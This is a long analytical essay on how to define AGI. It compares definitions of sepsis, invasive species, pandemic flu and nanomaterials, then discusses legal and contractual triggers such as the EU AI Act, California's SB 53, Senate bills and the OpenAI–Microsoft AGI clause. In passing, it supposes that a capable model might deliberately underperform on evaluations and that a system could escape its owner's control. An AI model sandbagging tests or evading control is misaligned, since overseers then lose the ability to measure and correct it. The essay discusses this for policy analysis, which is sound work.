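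Sartelli and colleagues also defended the older definitions by pointing to their record. A review of many studies had found that the share of sepsis patients who died within 28 days fell from 46.9% in 1991–1995 to 29% in 2006–2009. Recognising more mild cases can also lower the death rate, which weakens this evidence. If 40 of a hospital's 100 sepsis patients die, the death rate is 40%. If its doctors then also recognise 50 milder cases, of whom 2 die, the rate falls to 28% without anyone being saved. Singer and colleagues mention that doctors had become better at recognising sepsis, and that in some countries hospitals earned more by recording it.

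The agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, kept the older definitions of sepsis. Since October 2015 it had required hospitals to report whether they gave sepsis patients a set of treatments on time, including antibiotics within three hours. Pinson (2016) summarises the agency's reasons in *CMS responds to new sepsis-3 definition*. The agency had spent more than eight years developing the reporting measure, doctors understood the terms, and it feared that the new definition would delay diagnosis. It wanted rigorous clinical studies before changing anything.

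We don't know whether the agency's choice saved lives. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* followed 590 patients and found that those who got the required care died less often. But those patients were also less ill and easier to diagnose, and the difference in deaths disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Critics also worry that the measure leads doctors to give powerful antibiotics to people who don't need them, according to *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*.

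American hospitals therefore had more than one definition of sepsis. *Comparison of sepsis definitions as automated criteria* applied four sets of criteria to the same 286,759 hospital stays in St. Louis, and the number of stays that counted as sepsis varied with the criteria. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international treatment guidelines, accepted the new wording in 2017 but did not recommend quick SOFA.

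### Invasive species

In February 1999 President Bill Clinton signed *Executive Order 13112*, which defines an invasive species as an alien species whose introduction harms, or is likely to harm, the economy, the environment or human health. Federal agencies had to try to keep such species out, detect new arrivals quickly and control them. They could not fund anything likely to spread an invasive species unless they had publicly concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the harm.

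It makes sense for an order like this to mention harm, because most crops and farm animals in the United States came from other continents, and agencies weren't meant to eradicate species like wheat. A later order, *Safeguarding the Nation From the Impacts of Invasive Species* (2016), changed "alien species" to "non-native organism" but kept the condition about harm.

Ecologists were moving in the other direction. Richardson, Pyšek and colleagues (2000), in *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants*, had found that their field used its basic terms carelessly. In 157 papers that used the word "naturalized", they found four different meanings. The most common, in 29% of the papers, was "invasive".

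Ecologists proposed defining alien, naturalized and invasive plants by the barriers they have overcome. An alien plant has crossed a major geographical barrier, such as an ocean, with human help. It is naturalized if it also survives and reproduces for many generations without people replanting it. It is invasive if it then spreads well away from where it started. Plants that spread by seed meet this test if they produce offspring that themselves reproduce more than 100 metres away in less than 50 years. Plants that spread by roots or creeping stems must spread more than 6 metres in three years. The ecologists admitted that these distances were somewhat arbitrary, but botanists can apply them by measuring the spread and checking old records.

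Richardson and colleagues wanted people to use "invasive" with no suggestion of harm. They pointed out that English already had words for harmful species, "pest" and "weed", and that nobody had a standard way to assess how much damage a species does. They estimated that 50 to 80% of invasive plants are harmful. The rest include thale cress, a small plant that has spread widely with no detectable harm. They recommended the term "transformers" for the worst invasive plants, perhaps 10% of the total, which change whole ecosystems, for example by using up water or feeding fires.

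Defining "invasive" by spread made it possible to ask whether species that spread fast do more damage. Ricciardi and Cohen tested this in 2007, in *The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact*. They collected rates of spread for 67 species of plants, algae and animals, and scored each one's impact from 0 to 7. A score of 0 meant no demonstrable effect on native species, and 7 meant the species had cut the populations of at least two native species by more than 80% in several regions.

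The study found almost no relationship between a species' impact and its average rate of spread. The correlation was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between impact and how often a species established itself when people introduced it was 0.10, which could easily be chance. Goldfish have spread around the world without doing much ecological damage, while an Asian clam that had hardly spread did a lot of damage in San Francisco Bay.

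With only 67 species, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.2 could have produced the first result, so the study rules out a strong link but not a weak one. Ricciardi and Cohen mention other limits. They used each species' worst recorded damage, which may not have occurred where the species spread fastest. Species that haven't spread are less conspicuous, so biologists may have overlooked some of their effects. The ranking also leaves out economic damage and changes to habitats.

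Most importantly, they measured how badly a species affects the places it reaches, not the total harm it does. In 1999 the ecologist Ingrid Parker and colleagues had suggested writing total impact as

*I = R × A × E*,

where *R* is the area a species occupies, *A* is its average abundance there and *E* is the effect of each individual. If two species have the same *A* and *E* but one covers 100 times the area, it does 100 times as much harm. Spread can therefore matter a lot to a government even though it tells us little about *E*. General capability may be similar. It might not show whether a system has any particular dangerous skill, but it could still affect how much harm the system does if it has one.

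More than two decades later, ecologists and officials still had not agreed on what "invasive" meant. In 2011 the ecologist Tim Blackburn reported that most plant ecologists followed Richardson's scheme and most animal ecologists did not, and he and his colleagues proposed a framework to unite them. In 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, used "invasive" only for species with negative effects, and counted about 3,500 of them among 37,000 established alien species. A year later, *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science*, by Ismael Soto and a large group of ecologists, again recommended a definition based on spread. Meanwhile, the International Union for Conservation of Nature had adopted a separate scale for harm, from "minimal concern" to "massive". Someone who rates spread and harm separately can describe a species as fast-spreading and harmless without deciding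 what "invasive" means.

### Pandemic influenza

For several years a page on WHO's website described a flu pandemic as a new virus causing epidemics around the world "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". But in WHO's official planning guidance, the highest of the six alert levels, phase 6, depended on where the virus was spreading, regardless of how many people died. The version published in April 2009 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another.

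That same month, laboratories identified a new H1N1 flu virus in patients in California and soon after in Mexico. In early May, after a CNN journalist asked about the mismatch, WHO removed the words about deaths from its website. On 11 June it declared phase 6. There were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, and most patients had mild symptoms.

Many critics suspected that WHO had changed the definition so that it could declare a pandemic. WHO replied that the web page had never been its definition. Peter Doshi, who examined the dispute in WHO's own journal in 2011, found that WHO had defined the phases of a pandemic but had never formally defined "pandemic influenza" itself. So WHO had not, that spring, removed a severity condition from its official criteria for declaring a pandemic, but it had given the public good reason to believe that a pandemic meant mass death.

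The wording mattered partly because money depended on it. Several European governments, including Britain's, had signed contracts with vaccine makers that came into force when WHO declared phase 6. Britain's contract with one of its two suppliers had no break clause, which an official review criticised in 2010 because it made it harder to cancel doses when the virus turned out to be mild. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft later attached consequences to AGI, much as these contracts did to phase 6.

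In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts who helped write WHO's earlier flu guidance. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised WHO for secrecy and governments for wasting money. An independent committee chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that it found no evidence of wrongdoing. But it blamed WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently and for lacking a good way to measure severity, and it wanted simpler pandemic phases.

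Waiting for proof of severity would also have been risky, because a new flu vaccine takes about six months to make and governments had to order it before they knew how bad the next winter would be. The 1918 flu was fairly mild in the spring but killed tens of millions of people later. Early counts can also understate deaths. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 virus, but a 2012 study led by Fatimah Dawood estimated that it had killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year, mostly under 65.

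WHO later separated the two questions. In 2013 it replaced the six phases with four broader ones and advised countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments. In 2017 it published a method for assessing severity, with separate measures of how easily a flu virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how much it disrupts health care and society.

Then, in June 2024, WHO's member states put harm into a new legal category. Under the amended International Health Regulations, which came into force for most countries in September 2025, a "pandemic emergency" is an outbreak of an infectious disease that already counts as an international emergency and meets four further conditions:

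- It has spread widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It needs a rapid international response involving whole governments and societies.

The 2009 flu would probably have failed the second condition in most countries. The words "high risk" let WHO act before hospitals are full, but someone has to predict that they will fill. Because the category depends on how well health systems can cope, it measures risk and not just hazard, so the same virus might be a pandemic emergency in one decade and not in the next.

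WHO kept the older and broader "public health emergency of international concern" as a lower level of alert, so it can warn about a disease early without first showing that the disease will overwhelm hospitals.

### Nanomaterials

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide. Very small particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Gold particles of the right size, for example, look red. Some small particles may also be dangerous in ways that larger pieces are not. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long ones caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not.

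The European Parliament asked for a definition of nanomaterials in 2009, and the European Commission recommended one in October 2011. Under that definition, a material is a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. The Commission said the definition should depend on size alone, "without regard to hazard or risk".

Other rules deal with the danger. Since 2020, companies that register chemicals in the EU have had to describe any nano-sized forms separately and provide safety information about them. If a material that counts as nano turns out to be harmless, the company has lost some time and money on tests, but nobody has called its product dangerous.

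The Commission's 2011 definition still left some room for concern about harm. It let regulators lower the 50% threshold to as little as 1% where worries about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness justified it. A 2022 revision removed this option, so differing worries would no longer make the same powder count as nano under one law but not another. A 2009 EU law on cosmetics had taken a middle course. It covered only nanomaterials that were manufactured on purpose and did not dissolve or break down in the body. Whether a particle dissolves or breaks down is relevant to harm, since a particle that dissolves can't build up in someone's lungs, but a laboratory can measure this without deciding whether the material is dangerous.

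A purely physical definition still has odd results. In a powder where half of the particles are 50 nanometres across and half are 1,000, each large particle has 20³, or 8,000, times the mass of a small one. The small particles make up only about 0.01% of the powder's weight, yet the whole powder counts as a nanomaterial. If they made up 49% of the particles instead of 50%, it would not. In 2010 the Commission's scientific advisers had found no scientific reason to put the upper size limit at exactly 100 nanometres.

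Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, once wanted a definition of nanomaterials, but in 2011 he argued in *Nature* that regulators should do without one because no single size marks the point where materials become risky. He preferred a list of properties, such as size and surface area, with a level for each at which regulators would act. This is close to the proposal to replace AGI with several concepts.

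Titanium dioxide shows why the separate safety rules matter. Food companies used it for years as a white colouring in sweets and chewing gum. According to the European Food Safety Authority, at most half of the particles in the colouring were nano-sized, putting it at or below the threshold. The authority examined the small particles anyway, and in 2021 said it could no longer consider the colouring safe because it could not rule out DNA damage. The EU banned it from food the next year. A regulator that had looked only at materials above the threshold might have missed this possible risk.

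### Early warning and false alarms

The definitions ask for very different kinds of evidence.

| Definition | Does it require harm? | What someone must find out to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (2016) | Yes | Whether an infection has started to damage organs |
| Invasive species (US order) | Yes, actual or likely | What damage the species does or will probably do |
| Invasive plant (Richardson and colleagues) | No | How far it has spread, and how fast |
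| Flu pandemic, phase 6 (2009) | No | Whether outbreaks have taken hold in a second region |
| Pandemic emergency (2024) | Yes, actual or likely | Whether health systems and societies will cope |
| Nanomaterial (EU) | No | The sizes of its particles |

A definition that requires actual harm will always give a late warning. Ricciardi and Cohen note that an introduced species can take decades to have its greatest effect, and by then it may be impossible to remove. Adding "likely" or "high risk" to the definition solves this only if people can predict harm well. The hazard definition of AGI has an advantage here because it depends on what a system can do, whether or not the system has done it yet.

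Leaving harm out of a definition gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. By Richardson's estimates, a government that treated every invasive plant as harmful would be wrong about 20 to 50% of the time. If it spent as much on each plant as it takes to fight a "transformer", an invasive plant that changes ecosystems over a large area, about 90% of the plants would not need that much.

The consequences of including harmless cases in a definition depend on the rules and contracts tied to it. The EU's definition of nanomaterials and the definition of pandemic Phase 6 both left out harm. The EU's definition leads mainly to paperwork and tests, so including many harmless powders causes little trouble. Phase 6 brought expensive vaccine contracts into force, which led to a scandal when the 2009 pandemic turned out to be mild. Governments could have avoided much of that trouble without changing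 the definition by writing contracts that let them order fewer doses as they learned more about the virus.

### Research and adoption

Leaving harm out of a definition has mostly been better for research. Ricciardi and Cohen could not have done their study using the US government's definition, because every species in it would have been harmful already. The doctors who revised the definition of sepsis also wanted to help researchers, by giving them more consistent groups of patients. They probably succeeded to some extent, since the older definition included many people who were not very ill. But patients who are all in danger can still have quite different things wrong with them.

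None of these definitions was universally accepted. Thirty-one medical societies endorsed the new definition of sepsis, but Medicare kept the old one because it had built a national programme around it. Ecologists and governments have used "invasive" differently for more than 25 years, each for reasons that make sense in their own work. WHO has more authority over its terms, as astronomers did when they voted on "planet", but even its amended regulations don't bind the United States, which rejected them in 2025.

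I think the invasive species case is the closest to AGI. In both cases, the term already sounds threatening, scientists want to measure something, and governments want to prevent damage. The case suggests that a definition that leaves out harm can work well for researchers for decades, but that lawmakers will keep adding harm to it unless they have another term to use.

### Where the comparison with AGI fails

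All four fields had many past cases to learn from. Seymour and colleagues chose a cut-off of 2 points in advance, but could then test it against thousands of deaths. Flu experts had studied three twentieth-century pandemics. Nobody has a comparable record of AGI systems, partly because people don't agree on which systems count and partly because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe.

A short record without severe harm is not very reassuring. Suppose 30 highly capable systems have each run for a year and none has caused severe harm. If each had the same independent chance *p* of causing it, the probability of this record would be *(1 − p)*³⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 9.5%. The record would therefore be compatible with a risk of nearly one in ten for each system. Lowering that limit on the risk to 1% would take about 300 systems with the same clean record.

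Researchers already count less serious events instead, such as cheating on tasks or breaking into computers. But we don't know how well these events predict a catastrophe, whereas the doctors directly measured the outcome they cared about.

AI systems can also change in response to a definition, unlike patients or invasive species. A company can train its next model to fall just below the threshold, and a sufficiently capable model might deliberately do badly on a test. Hospitals that record more sepsis when it pays better are a mild example of the same problem, but the patient's organs fail or recover whatever the hospital records.

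## How each definition works as a trigger in law and in contracts

A law might require outside testing of any AGI before its release, and a contract might end a licence as soon as one party builds AGI. In both cases the definition is a trigger, a condition that brings duties into force when a system meets it. A trigger is harder to write than a definition that only gives researchers a shared vocabulary, because a judge has to rule yes or no on whether a system meets it, and a lot of money may depend on the ruling.

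### What a definition needs in law

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American law and from good drafting practice.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | It leaves out cases that don't need regulating for the law's purpose |
| Not under-inclusive | It covers the cases that do |
| Precise | People can tell clearly whether a case falls under it |
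| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, apply it |
| Practicable | They can apply it with little effort, using information they usually have |
| Flexible | It still works after the technology changes |

Some of these are legal requirements. EU laws must not go further than their aims require, and American courts can strike down a law so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in 1926.

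Schuett thinks "artificial intelligence" itself fails the most important requirements. Most definitions cover harmless game-playing programs. Some also leave out dangerous systems that work badly, such as a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, because they don't achieve their goals. The capability definition of AGI leaves out System C, the mediocre agent that gathers resources, for much the same reason.

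Schuett advises lawmakers to start from the risk they want to reduce and regulate its main causes, which may be a technique, a use or a capability. A law about facial recognition by the police, for example, doesn't need to define AI. AGI is harder to handle this way. Nobody could be sure which technique would produce it, and it has no particular use, so lawmakers could only target its distinctive capability, generality. Schuett doubts that anyone can define generality well enough for a law, mainly because he expects any definition to be very vague.

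Researchers have since made generality less vague. A law could define AGI as any system that scores at least 90% on a named set of tests. But a regulator would have to run all those tests, the score might depend on the software around the model, and developers would soon train their systems to pass or fail as they preferred. The definition would be more precise but less practicable and less flexible.

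Schuett suggests regulating capabilities that could lead to AGI instead, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, this definition covers a chess program that learns by playing against itself. A drafter would have to specify what kind of performance must improve and by how much, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

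### The cost of each kind of mistake

No trigger will catch every dangerous system and spare every harmless one, so lawmakers have to compare mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. The expected loss for each system is

*L = F × P(false alarm) + M × P(miss)*.

The argument from inductive risk used the same two costs to decide how much evidence to demand. Here they help to choose between triggers.

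The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose companies build 100 systems, of which 20 could do severe harm. Each dangerous system that the trigger misses causes $50 million in harm on average. The duty could be a safety test, which costs the maker of a harmless system $2 million, or a ban, which costs $100 million. For simplicity, the example assumes that dangerous systems do no harm if the trigger catches them, and it ignores what the duty costs their makers.

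| Trigger | Harmless systems caught | Dangerous systems missed | Loss per system with a test | Loss per system with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Capability | 18 | 8 | $4.36 million | $22 million |
| Autonomy | 1 | 12 | $6.02 million | $7 million |
| Hazard | 10 | 4 | $2.2 million | $12 million |

For the capability trigger with a test, the loss is 0.18 × $2 million + 0.08 × $50 million, or $4.36 million.

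If the duty is a test, the hazard trigger is best, because it misses the fewest dangerous systems and false alarms do little damage. If the duty is a ban, the autonomy trigger is best, although it misses more than half of the dangerous systems. A ban based on capability or hazard would do more damage than having no law. The systems and definitions are the same in both columns, so the best trigger depends on the duty it imposes.

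The ranking also depends on *M*, which nobody knows for a catastrophe. If a miss cost $500 million, the hazard trigger would be best even for a ban. The hazard trigger does well here only because its tests find 16 of the 20 dangerous systems. If they found 9, it would do worse than the capability trigger when the duty is to run a test.

### Three systems and one testing law

Suppose a law requires an outside safety test before release, and all three imagined systems need one. System A, the expert question-answerer, knows how to make poisons. System B can break into hospital computers. System C could escape its owner's control.

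| Trigger | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tested | Missed | Missed |
| Autonomy | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Hazard with capability | Tested | Missed | Missed |
| Hazard alone | Tested | Tested | Tested |

The autonomy trigger works worst, and it would give System A's maker an incentive to leave out the short program that turns the system into an agent.

Hazard alone looks like a perfect trigger only because the example tells us which systems are dangerous. In practice, a company would have to test its system to learn whether the law required a test. A company that didn't test would have no evidence that the law applied, so companies would have a reason not to test. A legislature could avoid this by requiring a simple check of every system, or by using something easier to measure to decide which systems need the full test.

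If System A were harmless, the capability trigger would require one unnecessary test. Many governments would accept that for a system with expert-level ability in nearly everything.

### The European Union's two steps

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI, but Schuett calls the term an "empty shell" because lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined what the draft regulated. The final Act, passed in 2024, added rules for general-purpose AI models. A model counts as general-purpose if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their makers have to document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties.

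This is close to a capability definition of AGI with a low threshold, and it tests Schuett's doubt about generality. The Act doesn't say how much generality is significant. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggested checking whether training the model took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and whether the model can generate language, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the category even if its training exceeded that number. The legal term is vague, as Schuett expected, but officials have made it usable by adding a number and examples.

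Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their makers must test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold after considering other evidence, including its autonomy and how many people use it.

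Danger can become relevant at a later stage, when a company whose model crosses the threshold argues in its defence that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The company has to make that case, and the duties apply until it succeeds. The Act therefore covers a poorly understood model that would fall outside the rules if a regulator had to prove danger.

The Act's category of general-purpose models still leaves out System B, because that system is narrow, and probably System C, because it is mediocre. The category doesn't have to cover every dangerous program, since other parts of the Act regulate particular uses, such as hiring and policing, and some other EU laws deal with hacking.

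### California's separate definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the type of model and the type of harm even further apart. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. "Catastrophic risk" has its own definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

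- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Under this law, the developer of a frontier model has to look for autonomy, dangerous skills and escape, but these properties don't determine whether a model counts as a frontier model. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, even if its model turns out to be harmless and the report wasn't strictly needed.

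The list of harms is clear but leaves gaps. Ten thousand frauds costing $200,000 each would do $2 billion of damage without any single incident reaching $1 billion. If System B killed 60 people by shutting down hospitals, it would still not create a "catastrophic risk" under this law, because it isn't a frontier model.

A computing threshold is precise and practicable, since a developer can count the operations and plan them in advance. It is less flexible. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in three years by one that takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶/27). The new model would fall below even the European threshold, despite having the same abilities.

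Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. Aguirre proposes including in the small model's total the computing used to train the large model and prepare the data. He would leave out trial models that people rejected. His rule closes a loophole but makes the count harder to check, especially if the large model belongs to another company.

### "And" and "or" in bills before Congress

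The senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, came closest to writing a hazard definition into law. In September 2025 they introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, that defines "artificial superintelligence" by three conditions. The AI must be able to:

- work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives
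- match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks
- potentially alter how it works, without human help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight" and so put humanity in serious new danger

A system has to meet all three conditions, or be easy to modify so that it does. The definition combines autonomy, capability and hazard. An agent that could do every human job for a year would not be superintelligent under the bill if nobody thought it could plausibly escape control.

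The bill's main duties don't depend on the definition, which makes this weakness less serious. Developers would have to join a federal testing programme if they trained a system with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California. Those who released such a system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would use the definition of superintelligence to assess whether systems might reach that point, and would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation.

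Vague words cause fewer problems in instructions to researchers than in a prohibition. The bill also defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that it includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500. Testers could ignore such trivial cases, but a judge applying a ban might not feel free to.

The bill had not become law a year later. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote after AI agents hacked into outside systems. At a hearing at the end of September, Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support it, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

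That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), gives two conditions, either of which would make a system superintelligent. The first is that it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and the second is that it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

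Joining the conditions in a definition with "and" rather than "or" greatly reduces the number of systems it covers. Suppose ten systems have human-level breadth, four could disempower humanity, and two of those four are also among the ten. A definition that requires both conditions covers two systems, while one that accepts either covers twelve (10 + 4 − 2).

The first condition in the Sanders and Casar proposal describes what many people would call AGI and doesn't mention danger, so even a harmless System A would be illegal. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. With the invented figures, false alarms matter much more when the trigger leads to a ban. Supporters could answer that misses matter even more, because humanity might not survive one. This answer assumes a very high value of *M*, and supporters need some evidence that broad capability makes such a disaster likely enough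 to justify a ban.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. A system can have these hazardous abilities without being generally capable. For example, a program that bluffs at poker already deceives humans, so the ban would need a much narrower description of deception.

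Three later bills would leave the decision about whether a model is dangerous until after testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced AI evaluated, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. If a harmless model triggered an evaluation, its developer would normally lose time and money but could still sell it.

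### Liability for autonomous, general and capable systems

Courts usually make people pay for harm only if they were at fault. Under strict liability, which applies to a few unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, people must pay however careful they were. Aguirre wants to extend strict liability to building and operating AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable, which is his definition of AGI. Anyone responsible could have to pay the full damages, and executives could face personal liability for gross negligence.

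A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, that its training and operation used relatively little computing, or that it was safe and controllable. Credible estimates would be enough to show low computing use. For the other claims, the developer would need a documented safety case accepted by an approved auditor or public agency. Doubt about a system would count against its developer, much as in the European Act.

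Strict liability limits the cost of false alarms. If a system never causes harm, its developer never pays damages, although it may still pay for insurance and a safety case. Expected damages also rise with the risk, so the developer has a reason to reduce the risk even if no regulator has measured it. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, its developer will pay $100,000 on average. At a 1 in 100 chance, the average is $10 million.

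Liability works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $5 billion that causes $500 billion in damage can pay only 1% of it, and no court could compensate anyone for human extinction. Aguirre therefore adds controls that apply before any harm occurs. Their strictness depends on how many of the three properties are strong.

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
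| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A stricter safety case, plus requirements such as an off switch that nobody can remove |

Above a fixed limit on computing, he would prohibit training and use until countries agreed to raise the limit.

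System B has one strong property, its skill. System C is autonomous and probably general, so it would need registration and audits even though it is mediocre. Covering System C is an advantage, because the capability and autonomy definitions both miss it. System A has two strong properties, or all three if someone could easily turn it into an agent. Under the liability rules alone, System B's developer could claim that its system was narrow, System C's developer could claim that its system was weak, and both could return to ordinary liability.

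Some proposals don't need a definition of AGI. Hawley announced a bill in September 2026 that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. At the hearing the next day, law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, Roll Call reported. He also warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Courts don't need to decide whether the machine was AGI if they only have to determine who caused the harm and how careful that party was. Lawmakers do need a definition when they want to hold some developers to a stricter standard than others.

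### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-known trigger that used the word "AGI" was in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "highly autonomous systems" and "economically valuable work", which gave the board a general idea of what to look for but no test.

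The purpose was to stop one investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI said should benefit everyone. Harm had no obvious role in this, because OpenAI wouldn't have wanted to hand over even a perfectly safe AGI if it could do most of the world's work.

Misclassification under a law can hurt people on all sides, but under this contract it would mainly have moved money and power from one company to the other. An early declaration would have ended Microsoft's rights to the newest models, and a late one would have left OpenAI sharing technology it wanted to keep to itself. Microsoft had good reason to want a numerical threshold, because the charter's definition was vague and OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and had the power to make it.

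In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a definition of AGI the previous year. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test was more exact than the charter, because profits are easier to estimate than intelligence is to define. But it was a poor guide to intelligence, because unintelligent products can also make money. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions. The companies could also still dispute whether a system met the test, because its capacity to earn $100 billion is a forecast until it has earned the money.

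A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Willison (2026) collects the successive wordings. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

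The panel reduced the conflict of interest but could not make the definition clearer, because experts who disagreed about whether AGI needs autonomy would still disagree as panel members. The fixed dates protected both companies more, since they limited how much could depend on the panel's decision. Several European governments lacked that protection in 2009, when their vaccine contracts came into force as soon as the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

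In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they changed the contract again. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* presents the new terms as simpler and more predictable. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so reaching AGI no longer ends them (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

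A date meets nearly all of Schuett's requirements for precision and practicability because anyone can check whether it has passed. It doesn't show whether a powerful new technology exists, but by 2026 the companies apparently preferred financial certainty to a clause that depended on that question.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI, while preparing to sell shares to the public, had said the model crossed the AGI threshold. But when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

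Under the previous year's contract, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the expert panel, and Microsoft might have lost research rights and revenue. After that clause was removed, Brockman could use the word without starting a legal dispute. We don't know whether he would have spoken differently before April, but the contract would have given him a strong reason to.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

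AI companies have also written triggers into their own safety policies. These policies describe particular dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model has them, and they mostly avoid the term "AGI". Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and Anthropic and OpenAI have used similar ones.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reached the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI then needed sufficient safeguards before releasing the model. At the "Critical" level, which concerned entirely new routes to severe harm, OpenAI also needed safeguards during development.

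This is a hazard trigger, but for one hazard at a time. It also accounts for the fact that hazard depends partly on the surrounding world. OpenAI compared the novice using its model with a novice who had only the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, each new model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and many small increases could add up to a large one without ever setting off the trigger.

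Companies may also act before they are sure. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had passed its threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Acting on such an uncertain result is right if a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. But under a contract like Microsoft's, the same uncertainty would have been a poor reason to end a party's rights.

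A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category of severe risk. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There may be good reasons for such changes, but the people a model could harm have no say in them.

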